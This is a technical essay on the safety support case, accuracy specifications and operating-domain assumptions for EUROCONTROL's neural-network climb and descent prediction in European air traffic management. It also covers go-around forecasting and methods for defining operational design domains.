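# Assumptions and monitoring criteria for an AI-based prediction service in air traffic management

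## The flight-prediction service and the rules it falls under

Air traffic management keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moving in an orderly flow. Controllers do part of this work, and other organisations supply weather reports, navigation signals, radar data and traffic forecasts. European law requires each of these suppliers to justify changes to its systems. Justifying a change is harder when it introduces a machine-learning model, because the model's behaviour comes from training on past data rather than from rules written by engineers. The justification rests on assumptions, which are conditions the supplier relies on but does not itself bring about. The supplier also needs measurements afterwards to show that the service still behaves as promised. In 2021, EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that supports air traffic management across Europe, published such a justification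 for a neural network that predicts how fast aircraft climb and descend.

### The Network Manager and the 4D trajectory

EUROCONTROL is also Europe's Network Manager. In that role it processes the flight plans that airlines file and balances traffic demand against airspace capacity, but it does not control aircraft. More than 100 services and 200 organisations worldwide connect to it, according to EUROCONTROL's *Optimised operational performance*.

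*Use of AI in Climb and Descent Calculation* (Krastev, 2021), the published justification for the neural network, lists three of the Network Manager's services that the new prediction would affect. The flight planning service processes flight plans and distributes them to the control centres along the route. Flow and capacity management compares expected traffic with what the airspace can handle. The third service assigns each flight a transponder code, the four-digit number that radar systems use to tell aircraft apart.

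All three draw on the 4D trajectory, the predicted path of a flight in three dimensions and time. In flow management, for example, it helps predict when a sector, the block of airspace that one team of controllers handles, will have more flights than it can take in an hour. To check a sector for ten o'clock, the Network Manager counts the trajectories that cross it around that time. If the count is too high, the Network Manager works with the local flow managers to reroute flights, move them to other levels, or regulate demand, usually by holding some aircraft on the ground. A wrong trajectory can therefore delay a flight for no reason, or hide an overload until the aircraft are in the air.

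A worked example in EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* gives the fullest public account of who uses the trajectory. EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, drafts the EU's aviation rules and the guidance on them. The users are airline dispatchers, controllers in towers and area centres, local flow managers, and the Network Manager's own duty team.

The Network Manager computes a flight's trajectory many times. Before airlines file their flight plans, it uses a tool called PREDICT, which assumes that a flight will follow the path that the same or a similar flight took in the recent past, according to the doctoral thesis *Machine learning for aircraft trajectory prediction*. The Network Manager computes the first proper trajectory from a valid flight plan. It then recalculates the trajectory after almost any update, such as a change of route, a delay, a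 different runway or a revised taxi time. Once the aircraft is airborne, it also recalculates whenever position reports show that the aircraft has strayed from the last computed profile.

For a normal day, EASA gives 30,000 flights, 5 million position reports and a rough estimate of 300 million computed trajectories, including the what-if scenarios run for flow management. That is about 10,000 trajectories per flight and nearly 3,500 per second. Krastev points out that staff can already check whether a trajectory looks realistic, but at that rate they can check only a tiny share.

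### Why climb and descent are hard to predict

In level cruise, an aircraft holds a steady height and a fairly steady speed. In a climb, small errors in the assumed climb rate add up. Suppose the predicted trajectory has an aircraft climbing 10,000 feet at 2,000 feet per minute, which takes five minutes. If the aircraft climbs at only 1,600 feet per minute, it takes six and a quarter minutes. At a ground speed of 360 knots, it will reach the higher level 7.5 nautical miles further along its route than predicted, and it may have flown through a sector it was predicted to fly over.

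The physics explains part of the difficulty. At constant speed, the rate of climb is roughly

(thrust − drag) × speed ÷ weight.

An aircraft 10 per cent heavier than assumed will climb about 9 per cent more slowly on that formula alone, and even more slowly in practice, because extra weight also adds drag. The Network Manager needs the trajectory a few hours before departure, when it does not know the take-off mass.

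Krastev lists three unknowns besides mass. Some airlines tell their crews to save fuel and others to save time, and this choice determines the climb speed. Controllers impose restrictions as traffic requires, such as stopping an aircraft's climb halfway while another passes overhead. The weather along the route may also differ from the forecast. Better software can't remove these unknowns, and because of them Krastev declines to estimate before an operational trial how much the neural network would improve accuracy. He requires only that the new predictions "in general" improve on the old ones. He expects the old method may do just as well for a flight that meets no restrictions and follows the manufacturer's advice.

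The old method takes its rates from the Base of Aircraft Data (BADA), where EUROCONTROL maintains performance figures for each aircraft type. Krastev describes BADA as a static database. Its figures are fixed for the typical aircraft of each type, so the rates are much the same for a half-empty airliner on a one-hour flight as for a full one with fuel for five hours.

### From BADA tables to a neural network

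The proposed change adds one software component, the AI module, and modifies another, Curtain, the application that builds the 4D trajectory. Krastev calls it "a relatively simple change", with no new hardware or staff procedures.

To build or update a trajectory, Curtain sends the AI module a request describing the flight. The module converts the description into numbers on a common scale, feeds them to the neural network and returns a predicted rate of climb or descent. Curtain checks that the rate is valid, then uses it to draw the climbing or descending part of the trajectory. If the prediction is missing or fails the check, Curtain is to fall back on an older calculation, for which Krastev suggests the BADA tables. The finished trajectory goes to the Network Manager's main systems: IFPS, which processes flight plans, ETFMS, which manages traffic flow, and PREDICT. Because these systems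 share Curtain, an error in the new module can reach all three.

EUROCONTROL trained the network on about 370 million samples from flights between January 2018 and September 2020. Each sample pairs a description of a flight with the aircraft's actual rate of climb or descent through a band of altitude. The network has six hidden layers, with 512 neurons in each of the first two and 64 in the last. Training reduced the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the difference between predicted and recorded rates.

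EASA lists ten inputs:

- the lower flight level of the altitude band
- the aircraft type
- the individual aircraft's registration
- the airline
- the day of the year
- the latitude and longitude of the departure airport (two inputs)
- the latitude and longitude of the destination (two inputs)
- the climb rate in the trajectory computed from the flight plan

None of the four unknowns is on that list. EUROCONTROL derived wind features from weather forecasts while preparing the data, but they aren't among the ten. So whatever the network has learned about mass or airline habits, it must have learned through stand-ins. A distant destination suggests a heavy fuel load, and the airline's identity suggests how its crews fly. These relationships can change without any change in the network's inputs, as when an airline adopts a new fuel policy, and the stand-ins then stop working.

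EASA's account uses the same label, FTFM, for the last input, a rate, and for the existing calculation, so the network seems to learn in part how to correct the older method's result. EUROCONTROL also measured the importance of each candidate input by permutation, which means scrambling one input at a time and recording how much the predictions worsen. For climb, the older rate ranked second, behind the flight level. "Replaces BADA" fairly describes what Curtain receives, but the new method probably still relies on the old one.

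The service has to respond quickly, and a call to a separate server would take too long, so EUROCONTROL built the module as a library that runs inside the same process as Curtain. Curtain is the ETFMS profiler, the process that computes trajectories. EASA classes it as mission-critical, meaning that if it fails, ETFMS fails. The new module therefore shares memory and processors with software that ETFMS depends on.

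Krastev requires the module to handle up to 100 requests per second, which looks low compared with an average of nearly 3,500 trajectories per second. Several profilers run in parallel, and not every recalculation necessarily involves a new climb or descent prediction, which may explain the gap. Krastev does not say whether the 100 requests per second apply to each process or to the whole system.

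### What has become of the module

The 2021 document was exploratory. The NM Lab, the Network Manager's development team for such projects, was still working on the module, and EASA wanted a real example for the guidance it was writing. Krastev marked the document as a draft and left the chapter for the evidence on each requirement "to be completed", subject to a later decision to implement. Two days before the document's date, *Fly AI*, a EUROCONTROL presentation (Bosman, 2021), had listed climb and descent prediction among the Network Manager's uses of AI.

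According to EASA, EUROCONTROL delivered the library to ETFMS and adapted Curtain to call it. It also replayed three days of 2020 traffic with the old and new predictions and found that the new ones lowered the average of its network measure by 4.6 to 6.1 per cent. EASA calls the improvement significant but gives no unit for the measure, so the percentages are hard to translate into delays or overloads. The model's robustness still had to be investigated, including how it handles airports or aircraft types absent from its training data.

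It is unclear whether the module ever entered live service, as neither EASA nor Krastev records a decision to deploy it. *AI for the Aviation Network* (Cramet, 2024), an overview of the NM Lab's work, includes flight prediction as an area of activity but describes only other projects, such as runway spacing and speech recognition. Research on trajectories has continued in the NETWORK TBO project. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, reports that two of that project's solutions should be ready for deployment preparation from 2026. One of them covers the use of trajectories that aircraft compute on board and transmit to the ground, which is another way to address the same shortage of information. It is safest to read the 2021 case as describing a working prototype whose supporting argument is unfinished.

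### Safety cases and safety support cases

The argument takes its form from Regulation (EU) 2017/373, which sets common requirements for providers of air traffic management and air navigation services. The regulation treats providers differently depending on whether they deliver air traffic services. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance (AMC) and Guidance Material (GM) to Part-ATM/ANS.OR* (2017) includes flight information, advisory and alerting services in that category, along with air traffic control. The relevant provision for all other providers, including the Network Manager, is point ATM/ANS.OR.C.005.

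An air traffic services provider that changes its functional system (the people, procedures, hardware and software that deliver a service) must write a safety case arguing that the change is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. This requires analysing what could go wrong and judging the risk. A provider under C.005 instead writes a safety support case, which must show that its service will behave and, in the rule's words as quoted by EASA, "continue to behave only as specified in the specified context". It must also define monitoring criteria, the measurements that will demonstrate this once the change is in operation. The duty applies whether the change was made to improve the service or for business reasons, and it can arise without new software, for instance when the conditions around the service change. In 2023 the EU added separate regulations on the conformity of the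 equipment itself.

EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Commission Regulation (EU) XXXX/XXX*, a draft that accompanied a 2014 opinion on the future rules, explains the reason for the split at length. Its example is a navigation signal. The organisation that transmits the signal has little idea who is using it, where, for what purpose or with which other services. It can promise that the signal will have a certain accuracy, but it can't say whether a particular aircraft is safe, because that depends on the other aircraft nearby and on what a controller has told them to do.

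Controllers have that view. They watch the traffic, revise the plan when an aircraft departs from it, and issue new instructions. According to EASA, this cycle keeps the airspace safe, so only the air traffic services provider can assess the risk. Other providers, which in EASA's account include flow management, are responsible for the "trustworthiness" of what they supply. EASA adds that a safety support case is not inferior to a safety case and may need just as much confidence, because it can be extremely hard to prove that something behaves only as specified.

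Under this division of labour, a failure that the supplier leaves out of the specification may be missing from both kinds of case. A controller's organisation can plan for the failures it has been told about, so the specification has to describe how the service can fail as well as how it should work. EASA therefore expects the agreed definition of a service to include loss of information and every form of corruption.

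Who must assess a change also depends on whether it alters the service specification. If a supplier's system change alters the service, the supplier passes the new specification downstream, and the air traffic services provider must assess how the difference affects safety. If the supplier shows that the service is unchanged, no one downstream has to do anything. EASA describes this as the only situation in which a safety support case does not need an accompanying safety case. The climb-and-descent module falls into this category. Krastev concluded that the change would not alter the specifications of any of the three services, because they describe what users receive and do not mention the software that computes it. On that finding, no air traffic services provider would have to assess the neural network, and the argument rests entirely on the Network Manager's claim that its services still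 behave only as specified.

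## What it means for a prediction service to behave only as specified

A promise that the service will behave "only as specified" is meaningful only if someone can tell, for any output, whether the specification allows it. This is easy for transponder codes, because two aircraft in the same area either share a code or they don't. It is harder for predicted climb rates, because almost none are exactly right. Whoever writes the specification has to decide how large an error is acceptable, how often larger errors may occur, and on which flights.

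### What EASA asks of a specification

Under EASA's guidance on the regulation, a specification defines a service by its functions, its performance and the form of its interfaces. It also records the operating context, meaning the conditions in which those statements hold. The provider then has to work out what happens when a component, or a service that component relies on, fails, and define degraded modes where necessary.

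EASA lists thirteen forms a failure can take, such as more, less, faster, slower, earlier, later and reverse. For the climb-and-descent module, failures could include a rate that is too high, one that reaches Curtain too late to use, or one with the wrong sign, which would turn a climb into a descent.

The word "only" means the provider must also argue that the system as built has no behaviour beyond what the specification describes, including any extras added for commercial reasons. When it reuses existing software, it should identify everything the software can do and make sure that unneeded functions can't start by accident or cause harm. This matters for the AI module because EUROCONTROL built it as a general-purpose library. According to EASA's worked example, the library lets a programmer swap two loaded prediction models by exchanging their names, and it can replace an invalid input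 with an acceptable value. Both functions are useful, but a swap at the wrong moment would give Curtain the output of a different model in the correct format, and a replaced input could yield a plausible rate based on a value that nobody had supplied.

Finally, the provider must be able to observe and measure each specified property, directly or indirectly, with enough certainty to support the confidence it wants from the argument. Terms such as "accurate" and "realistic" don't meet this requirement until someone defines how to measure them.

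### When a forecast counts as incorrect

Krastev's glossary defines "incorrect" as "inaccurate; wrong", and several of his safety support requirements depend on the word. For example, the AI module must return an error code if it can detect an incorrect prediction, and Curtain must have its own means of detecting incorrect predictions. A dedicated test is meant to refine the threshold for a valid prediction, but the document doesn't give a value for that threshold.

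Read literally, the definition makes nearly every prediction incorrect. If the network predicts a climb rate of 2,000 feet per minute and the aircraft climbs at 1,990, the prediction is inaccurate, though no user would complain. A prediction of 20,000 feet per minute is plainly wrong. Krastev lists the supply of incorrect demand data as one of the degraded modes for flow management, so the specification has to set a limit on acceptable error somewhere between these two cases to distinguish ordinary forecast error from a degraded service.

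The line also can't be the one that Curtain applies before using a prediction. Curtain can reject an implausible rate at that point, but the error in a plausible rate becomes known only after the flight.

### Why "in general" gives no bound

Krastev's requirement that the network should "in general" improve on BADA could mean that it should be closer on most flights or that its average error should be lower. A method can meet one of these criteria and fail the other. If the new method is one minute closer than BADA on 90 flights out of 100 and ten minutes worse on the other ten, it is better on most flights, but its total error is 100 − 90 = 10 minutes higher, so its average error is higher too. If it is instead one minute worse on the 90 flights and ten minutes closer on the other ten, its average error is lower even though it is worse on most flights.

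Neither reading limits the error itself. For example, the average error might be 3.0 minutes with the network and 3.2 with BADA, then rise to 5.0 and 5.3 two years later, after airlines have changed how they fly. The network would meet the requirement both times, although users would now receive a much worse forecast. Conversely, EUROCONTROL could improve BADA and put the network in breach without any change in the network's output. A comparison with BADA therefore can't supply what EASA wants, which is monitoring criteria with bounds such that a service is behaving as specified if its measurements stay within them.

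The requirements beneath this one don't fill the gap. Krastev asks for industry-recognised technology, correct generalisation to new flights, an interface that Curtain can use, a minimum processing speed, and a Curtain that can process the results. A module could meet all of these except generalisation and still predict badly. EUROCONTROL would verify generalisation with real flight plans, but Krastev sets no pass mark for it. Under EASA's test of completeness, the requirements together must necessitate all the specified behaviour.

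The lack of a credible estimate before an operational trial is a fair reason not to promise a particular gain, but a weaker reason to set no error limit. The Network Manager can measure the error of its existing service on archived flights and require the new service to do no worse than that fixed value.

EUROCONTROL measured the improvement in replayed traffic, and Gheorghe (2024), in *Prediction of Aircraft Take-off Weight using Machine Learning*, a thesis she wrote during a traineeship there, gives a unit that EASA's account omits. The team compared predicted and flown trajectories in flight levels, which are steps of 100 feet. On both of the days she lists, the network cut the maximum deviation by about 11 per cent. For 14 February 2020, it lowered the average from 544,428 to 514,225. These figures must be totals of some kind, because over 500,000 flight levels is more than 50 million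 feet, but neither Gheorghe nor EASA explains what the team added up. The figures support the claim of an improvement but can't be used to set a limit. Gheorghe also reports that EUROCONTROL suspended the project because other work had priority, which may be why there is no record of a decision to deploy the network.

### A measurable alternative

A requirement with a bound might read like this, with every figure in it illustrative:

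> For each listed group of jet departures, the predicted time from take-off to flight level 250 shall be within 2 minutes of the actual time on at least 95 per cent of flights in any calendar month. The prediction used is the last one computed at least three hours before the aircraft is due to leave its stand.

For a group of N flights, the test is

(number of flights with |flown time − predicted time| > 2 minutes) ÷ N ≤ 0.05.

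The error is measured in time because users receive a trajectory and never see the climb rate. Time is counted from take-off so that a late departure isn't mistaken for a bad climb forecast. At a ground speed of 360 knots, a two-minute error is 12 nautical miles, which might be harmless in a large sector but serious in a small one, so the people who use the forecast should set the tolerance.

The choice of measure also affects what the network learns to predict. EASA reports that EUROCONTROL trained it to minimise the mean absolute error. Gheorghe instead names the root mean square error, which gives large errors more weight because it squares them before averaging. Suppose seven of ten similar flights climb at 2,000 feet per minute, while the other three level off partway and average 1,000. If the network must give one forecast for all ten, the mean absolute error is smallest at the median,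 2,000, and the root mean square error is smallest at the mean, 1,700, although none of the flights averaged that rate. The specification therefore has to name the measure.

Groups matter because good predictions for many easy flights can hide bad predictions for a smaller number of others. Suppose that in one month 4 per cent of 19,000 short-haul departures and 20 per cent of 1,000 long-haul departures exceed the tolerance. That makes 760 + 200 = 960 exceedances in 20,000 flights, or 4.8 per cent, so the service passes overall even though one long-haul flight in five is outside the tolerance. Very small groups have the opposite problem, because with 20 flights a month a single exceedance uses up the whole allowance.

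The time horizon is needed because the Network Manager recomputes trajectories so often. The last trajectory before the aircraft reaches the level will be nearly perfect, but it comes too late for a flow manager who had to act hours earlier. Three hours before departure is also roughly when the best-connected airports start sending the Network Manager updated taxi times and departure routes, so a forecast made then lacks most of those updates.

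A service could meet even this requirement and still give wrong hourly counts for some sectors. If every flight reached the level a minute and a half later than predicted, none would exceed the tolerance, but all the traffic would have shifted in the same direction. These errors wouldn't partly cancel in a count, as errors in both directions do. A second limit of, say, half a minute on the average signed error would catch this.

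### What counts as the true outcome

All of this depends on a record of what the aircraft did, which has to be constructed. EUROCONTROL started from archived profiles of flown trajectories. It calculated the climb rate between consecutive points and interpolated linearly to find when the aircraft passed each flight level. It applied a five-value moving average to remove noise, then dropped samples with unrealistic rates and "yo-yo" flights, which climb and descend several times. EASA gives the cut-off as 1,000 feet per minute. This is presumably a misprint, because airliners often climb twice as fast, yet the filter removed only about 0.1 per cent of samples.

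The profiles rely mostly on radar reports, which according to Gheorghe arrive every 30 seconds. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute gains 1,000 feet between two reports. If it levels off for a minute, five successive rates might be 2,000, 2,000, 0, 0 and 2,000. Their average is 1,200, although the aircraft never climbed at that rate. So the smoothing that removes radar noise may also blur the level-offs that determine which sector an aircraft enters. Gheorghe prefers the positions that aircraft themselves broadcast, which one of her sources samples every five seconds.

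It makes sense to leave yo-yo flights out of the training data, but the live service still has to predict them. If the provider also leaves them out of its accuracy figure, the promised accuracy applies only to the flights that are easier to predict, and the specification should state this.

People change flights by acting on the forecast, a deeper problem that better data won't solve. Suppose a sector can take 40 aircraft in an hour and the forecast is 45. The Network Manager holds five on the ground, and 40 arrive. The forecast looks wrong by five, although 45 might well have come without it.

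The provider should probably keep the flights affected by flow measures and report them as a separate group. The Network Manager takes part in these measures, so it should be able to identify those flights. Discarding them would remove flights from the busiest sectors, where the forecast matters most. Most flow measures trigger a new trajectory calculation for the flights they affect, but comparing the outcome with that later trajectory would test only a forecast made with knowledge of the measure.

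When a controller stops a climb by radio, the flown profile shows the level-off but not the reason for it. The provider therefore has to choose whether to judge predictions against the path the aircraft flew or the path it would have flown without the instruction. For flow management, the flown path is the right standard because it determines which sectors have to handle the aircraft. It also fits the way EUROCONTROL trained the network. If controllers nearly always stop the climb at a certain level after departure from one airport, the network can learn that habit from past flights. The drawback is that a month of unusual traffic or weather can push the service over its limit even when the software has no fault.

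### Forecasting an event: the SafeOPS case

A tolerance works for a quantity such as a climb time, but not for a forecast of whether something will happen. SafeOPS, an EU-funded research project, studied a forecast of this second kind, using a prototype that warns tower controllers when an approaching aircraft is likely to break off its landing and climb away, a manoeuvre called a go-around. Go-arounds are routine, but awkward if the controller has just cleared another aircraft to take off into the same airspace. They occur on about 3 in 1,000 approaches in Europe, according to *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Beller, Humm and colleagues, 2022).

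A service that delivers probabilities has to specify calibration, which means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, of all the approaches that a model gives a 30 per cent chance of a go-around, about 30 per cent should end in one. Calibration can only be tested over a collection of forecasts, because neither a landing nor a go-around on a single approach would show that a 30 per cent forecast was wrong.

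Checking calibration takes a lot of data. Among 100 forecasts of 30 per cent, the expected number of go-arounds is 30, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6, so any count from 21 to 39 is compatible with good calibration. If one go-around in ten receives such a forecast (an illustrative figure), observing 30 of them takes 300 go-arounds, or 100,000 approaches at a rate of three go-arounds per 1,000. An airport with 500 landings a day would need 200 days to collect this data, and the result still couldn't distinguish a true rate of 30 per cent from one of 25.

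Besides calibration, the specification needs a measure of how well the forecasts separate the approaches that end in a go-around from the rest. A model that gave every approach a 0.3 per cent chance of a go-around would be almost perfectly calibrated but useless, because its forecast would be the same for both groups.

Hansen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Go-Around Prediction Modelling*, estimated the probability of a go-around in real time for flights within 10 nautical miles of the runway at New York JFK and San Francisco. Abate and Humm (2022), in *D3.2 Integrated risk framework*, found that controllers prefer exact information to a probability they aren't sure how to react to. The SafeOPS team therefore chose a yes-or-no alert. They tuned it for a precision of 90 per cent (nine in ten alerts come true) and accepted a recall of about 20 per cent (it catches about one go-around in five).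 Given that precision, controllers found the missed go-arounds acceptable, according to CORDIS's *Integrating predictive AI into air traffic management workflows*.

In 10,000 approaches with 30 go-arounds, such a tool catches 6 and misses 24. It raises six or seven alerts, of which on average fewer than one is false. It is right about 99.75 per cent of approaches, but a tool that never raised an alert would be right about 99.7 per cent. Overall accuracy is therefore a useless property to specify here, while precision and recall are informative.

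A controller can conclude little from the absence of an alert. On the same figures, the chance of a go-around is then 24 in about 9,993, or 0.24 per cent, compared with 0.30 per cent for approaches in general. Beller and colleagues warn that the absence of a go-around prediction is not a prediction of a landing, and that controllers should not base a take-off clearance on it. A specification that gave only the precision would not cover the no-alert case. Abate and Humm named controllers mistaking the forecasts for exact information as the main unwanted effect, but considered it highly unlikely.

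SafeOPS also had to determine the true outcome of each approach. Its team wrote an algorithm to sort past approaches into landings and go-arounds, inspected samples of the go-arounds by eye, and compared monthly totals with an air traffic provider's count. In live use, the outcome would depend partly on the alert. If a warned controller keeps a departing aircraft off the runway, the approaching aircraft may land, and the alert will count as false. The project ended before deployment, and its team had not investigated the tool's reliability thoroughly.

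The climb requirement proposed above resembles calibration in that no single late climb can refute it. A tolerance of two minutes with 5 per cent of exceedances is a claim that 95 per cent of flights will fall inside a four-minute window.

### Whether anyone can specify a learned function

A more basic objection is that no learned component can meet the condition of "no unspecified behaviour". Engineers can check conventional code against a written description of each function, but a neural network has no such description. EUROCONTROL's network has about half a million adjustable weights if its layers are fully connected, and none of them corresponds to a rule that an engineer could review. The network learned from samples, which can make such systems harder to trust in critical situations, according to a report published by EASA. For a rare combination of aircraft, airline and airport, nobody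 has written down what the network should return or knows in advance what it will return.

The specification applies to the service. Users of flow management receive sector counts and trajectories, and a limit on errors in these outputs applies whether BADA tables or a neural network produced them. Krastev relies on this when he places the AI module outside the scope of the service specifications. EASA's guidance gives him some support, since it treats a specification as complete when it holds for a defined context, and says that this restriction makes the task practical. A specification can also be complete without listing every output, as long as every possible output falls into a class it covers: within tolerance, outside tolerance but within the permitted share, or part of a degraded mode.

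This answers the objection as far as the wording of the specification goes, but it doesn't show how a provider could prove that the service meets the specification. EASA accepts that testing at the boundary with users is almost never sufficient, and expects the provider to divide the system into parts small enough to verify. One of those parts is the network, so the provider still has to show that the network behaves as specified. It can test the network on data not used in training, as EUROCONTROL did with a randomly chosen 5 per cent of its data. But each sample covers one altitude band of one flight. If EUROCONTROL drew the 5 per cent sample by sample, the network could have been trained on one part of a climb and tested on another part of the same climb, which would make the test easier than live service.

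The reply also works only if the service specification includes a requirement for accuracy. Krastev argues that the change leaves the specifications untouched, and mentions that the performance criteria for availability and reliability stay the same. He doesn't mention accuracy there, although the change is meant to improve it and EASA requires the specification to cover everything that has changed in the service. If the Network Manager's specifications contain an accuracy figure, Krastev's case should show that the network meets it. If they don't, the Network Manager could replace BADA with a worse predictor and still behave as specified.

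## Assumptions about inputs and operating conditions

Even a specification with a firm accuracy limit holds only under certain conditions. The Network Manager's predictions might be within two minutes for 95 per cent of flights while airlines fly much as they did in the years covered by the training data, then miss that limit once airlines change how they fly. The Network Manager can't make airlines keep their habits, so it has to base its argument on the assumption that they will, and that assumption is useful only if someone can check it.

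### Assumptions, requirements, limitations and context

The aircraft's registration, one of the network's ten inputs, shows how an assumption, a requirement and a limitation differ. "Airlines file the correct registration before departure" is an assumption, a condition that the argument relies on but doesn't bring about. "The AI module shall reject a registration in the wrong format" is a requirement, because the Network Manager can build the check. "The service promises no particular accuracy for an aircraft in its first month of operation" is a limitation, which narrows what the provider claims. The operating context, the full set of conditions under which the specification holds, would include the condition that a flight has filed a plan with the Network Manager and flies in its area.

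Whether a statement is an assumption or a requirement depends on who can make it true, so changing the design can change which it is. For example, if the Network Manager began checking every aircraft registration against national registers, much of the assumption about airlines would become a requirement on the Network Manager's own software.

Krastev treats requirements as internal mitigations of failures and assumptions as external ones. This definition of an assumption is narrower than the one used here. For example, the accuracy of the forecasts depends on an airline keeping its fuel policy, even though doing so doesn't mitigate any failure. An analysis that starts from failures will tend to miss conditions that matter when nothing has failed. Krastev's three assumptions all concern failures (exhausted computing resources, a run of wrong predictions and the loss of the fallback calculation),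 and none concerns the data that the network receives. Krastev justifies each assumption but doesn't give it an owner, an observable sign or a bound.

Those missing parts matter because EASA expects the monitoring criteria to indicate that the assumptions remain valid. EASA prescribes no format for an assumption, but monitoring one requires something to observe and a bound to compare it with. Detecting a breach achieves little unless a named owner has to respond.

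### What EASA expects of an operating context

EASA's guidance on the regulation also sets conditions for the provider's description of the operating context. The provider must be able to show that the description is true in all the circumstances and environments in which it intends the service to run. The description must also be complete, coherent and internally consistent. It must be possible to observe and measure, directly or indirectly, whether the description is true and complete, with as much certainty as the provider wants from the argument. EASA doesn't require internal consistency to be measurable, presumably because a reviewer can check it on paper.

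The operating context should define traffic levels by a measurable range, such as 15,000 to 38,000 flights a day (illustrative figures), because nobody can say when "normal European traffic" stops being normal. If the context includes every flight filed with the Network Manager but excludes aircraft types absent from the training data, a flight plan for a new type is both included and excluded. The provider can resolve this contradiction with a rule that sends such flights to the fallback calculation.

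Completeness is much harder to measure, because checking the listed conditions can't reveal a missing one. The evidence has to be indirect. If forecast errors grow while every listed condition still holds, the list is probably missing a condition.

EASA also wants the provider to show that it tested a component in conditions that match those it claims for the service. Tests in one setting may not be enough for a component that several systems share, such as Curtain, which IFPS, ETFMS and PREDICT all use. PREDICT works before airlines file their flight plans, so the registration it supplies may belong to the aircraft that flew the route last week. Tests with filed flight plans would not cover that use.

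### The operational domain and the operational design domain

EASA's guidance on machine learning describes operating conditions at two levels. The operational domain applies to the whole system that contains the learned component, in this case Curtain and the AI module. The operational design domain applies to the learned component alone and is more detailed. It lists the parameters that matter, the range of each, and the distribution of values within that range.

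A change in the distribution of traffic can increase the average error even if every flight stays within range. Suppose the average error is one minute for airliners and four for business jets, and the training data contain 99 airliners for every business jet. The average error for that mix is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03 minutes. If business jets came to make up half the traffic, it would rise to 2.5 minutes, even though the training data included both kinds of aircraft.

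The ranges in the operational design domain can be narrower than those for the system. A developer might restrict the network to aircraft types that it predicts well, and the rest of the system must then handle the others. Occasionally the ranges are wider. For example, if the service's upper limit is flight level 410, training on climbs to flight level 450 might improve predictions near that limit. One parameter's range can also depend on another's, as flight level 390 is ordinary for a jet but not for a turboprop.

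EASA defines an outlier as a value outside the range of at least one parameter. An inlier is a wrong value that looks acceptable, such as an altitude in metres recorded as feet. A novelty falls within every listed range, but would fall outside the domain if the developer had listed one more parameter. For example, a nearly empty airliner in spring 2020 had a familiar type, airline and route, but the number of passengers was not a parameter. Range checks detect outliers but not inliers or novelties.

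EASA's worked example for the climb-and-descent module contains no table of ranges. It claims that the data are representative because the archive holds everything the Network Manager's systems processed for the European area where the trajectories apply. As evidence of completeness, it cites the nearly three years of data and the archive's daily use by thousands of people. However, EASA defines a representative data set as one whose key characteristics have a distribution similar to that in the intended application, and full geographic coverage doesn't establish this similarity.

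EASA describes this guidance as neither definitive nor detailed. It has since proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, linked to the EU's AI Act. The proposal opened for three months of consultation in November 2025, with a second planned for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

### Defining a domain from the system's purpose

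EASA asks developers to define both domains but doesn't prescribe a method. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, proposed one at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). It has five steps:

1. Describe who will use the system and how, including scenarios in which conditions fall outside its design.
2. List the system's operating conditions in a table, grouped into fixed surroundings, environment and moving objects. Each row includes or excludes a condition and gives its value and unit.
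3. Break the system down into functions and mark those that a learned component performs.
4. Derive the operational design domain from the system's table. Keep the relevant rows, convert them into quantities that the component receives, and add columns for the distribution and the source of the data.
5. Use the result to help choose the component's inputs and architecture.

Under the framework, any condition missing from the table counts as having no effect on the system. Every omission is therefore an assumption that the developer has to validate.

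The test case was PYCASX, a research system modelled on ACAS X, which warns pilots of a possible collision and advises them how to avoid it. ACAS X looks up its advice in precomputed tables that are hard to fit on certified aircraft hardware, so PYCASX uses neural networks to compress them. One network gives vertical advice and another horizontal advice.

The vertical network provides an example of the conversion in step 4. The system's table gives an altitude range of 10,000 to 66,000 feet, but the network uses only the difference in height between the two aircraft. Each aircraft can climb or descend at up to 5,000 feet per minute, and the network covers up to 60 seconds ahead. The largest relevant difference is therefore (5,000 + 5,000) feet per minute × 1 minute = 10,000 feet, which is the limit in the network's table.

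Werner and colleagues judged their result against 11 requirements drawn from EASA's objectives. It met eight fully and three partly. One of the three concerns the parameters of the operational design domain, and it was only partly met because the distribution column is empty except for constants. The team could fill in that column only after collecting the data, so the test case doesn't show whether the method can produce a usable distribution.

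They also compared their domain for the horizontal network with one from MLEAP, an EU research project on approving machine learning. The MLEAP domain has six parameters, while theirs has 18 rows in the table (16 according to the text). The extra rows include the type of aircraft. If it weren't specified, a developer could mix helicopters into the training data. A longer list is easier to review, but the comparison doesn't show that a network built from it performs better.

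Three rows contain assumptions that are plainly false in operation. One sets the pilot's reaction time to zero seconds, and the other two set each aircraft's GPS error to zero. Listing them in the table at least lets a reviewer challenge them. For EUROCONTROL's module, the source column would have shown that one of the ten inputs comes from the older climb calculation.

The format can't express conditions that involve several parameters or change over time. For example, it would have to list flight levels up to 390 and both jets and turboprops as separate conditions, which would allow a turboprop at flight level 390.

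### Deriving a domain from recorded data

Recorded data can capture such combinations without anyone having to write them down. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as an anchor point in a space with one dimension per parameter. Each anchor i has an affinity function, which equals 1 at the anchor and falls towards 0 with distance:

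αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ (xₖ − xᵢₖ)² ÷ vᵢₖ)

Here x is the condition to be judged, k runs over the parameters, and vᵢₖ sets how quickly the affinity falls in each dimension. The method combines the anchors' affinities as

α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)).

If a condition has affinities of 0.6 and 0.5 to two anchors and zero to the rest, its total affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The total is therefore higher when a condition is close to several recorded conditions than when it is close to only one.

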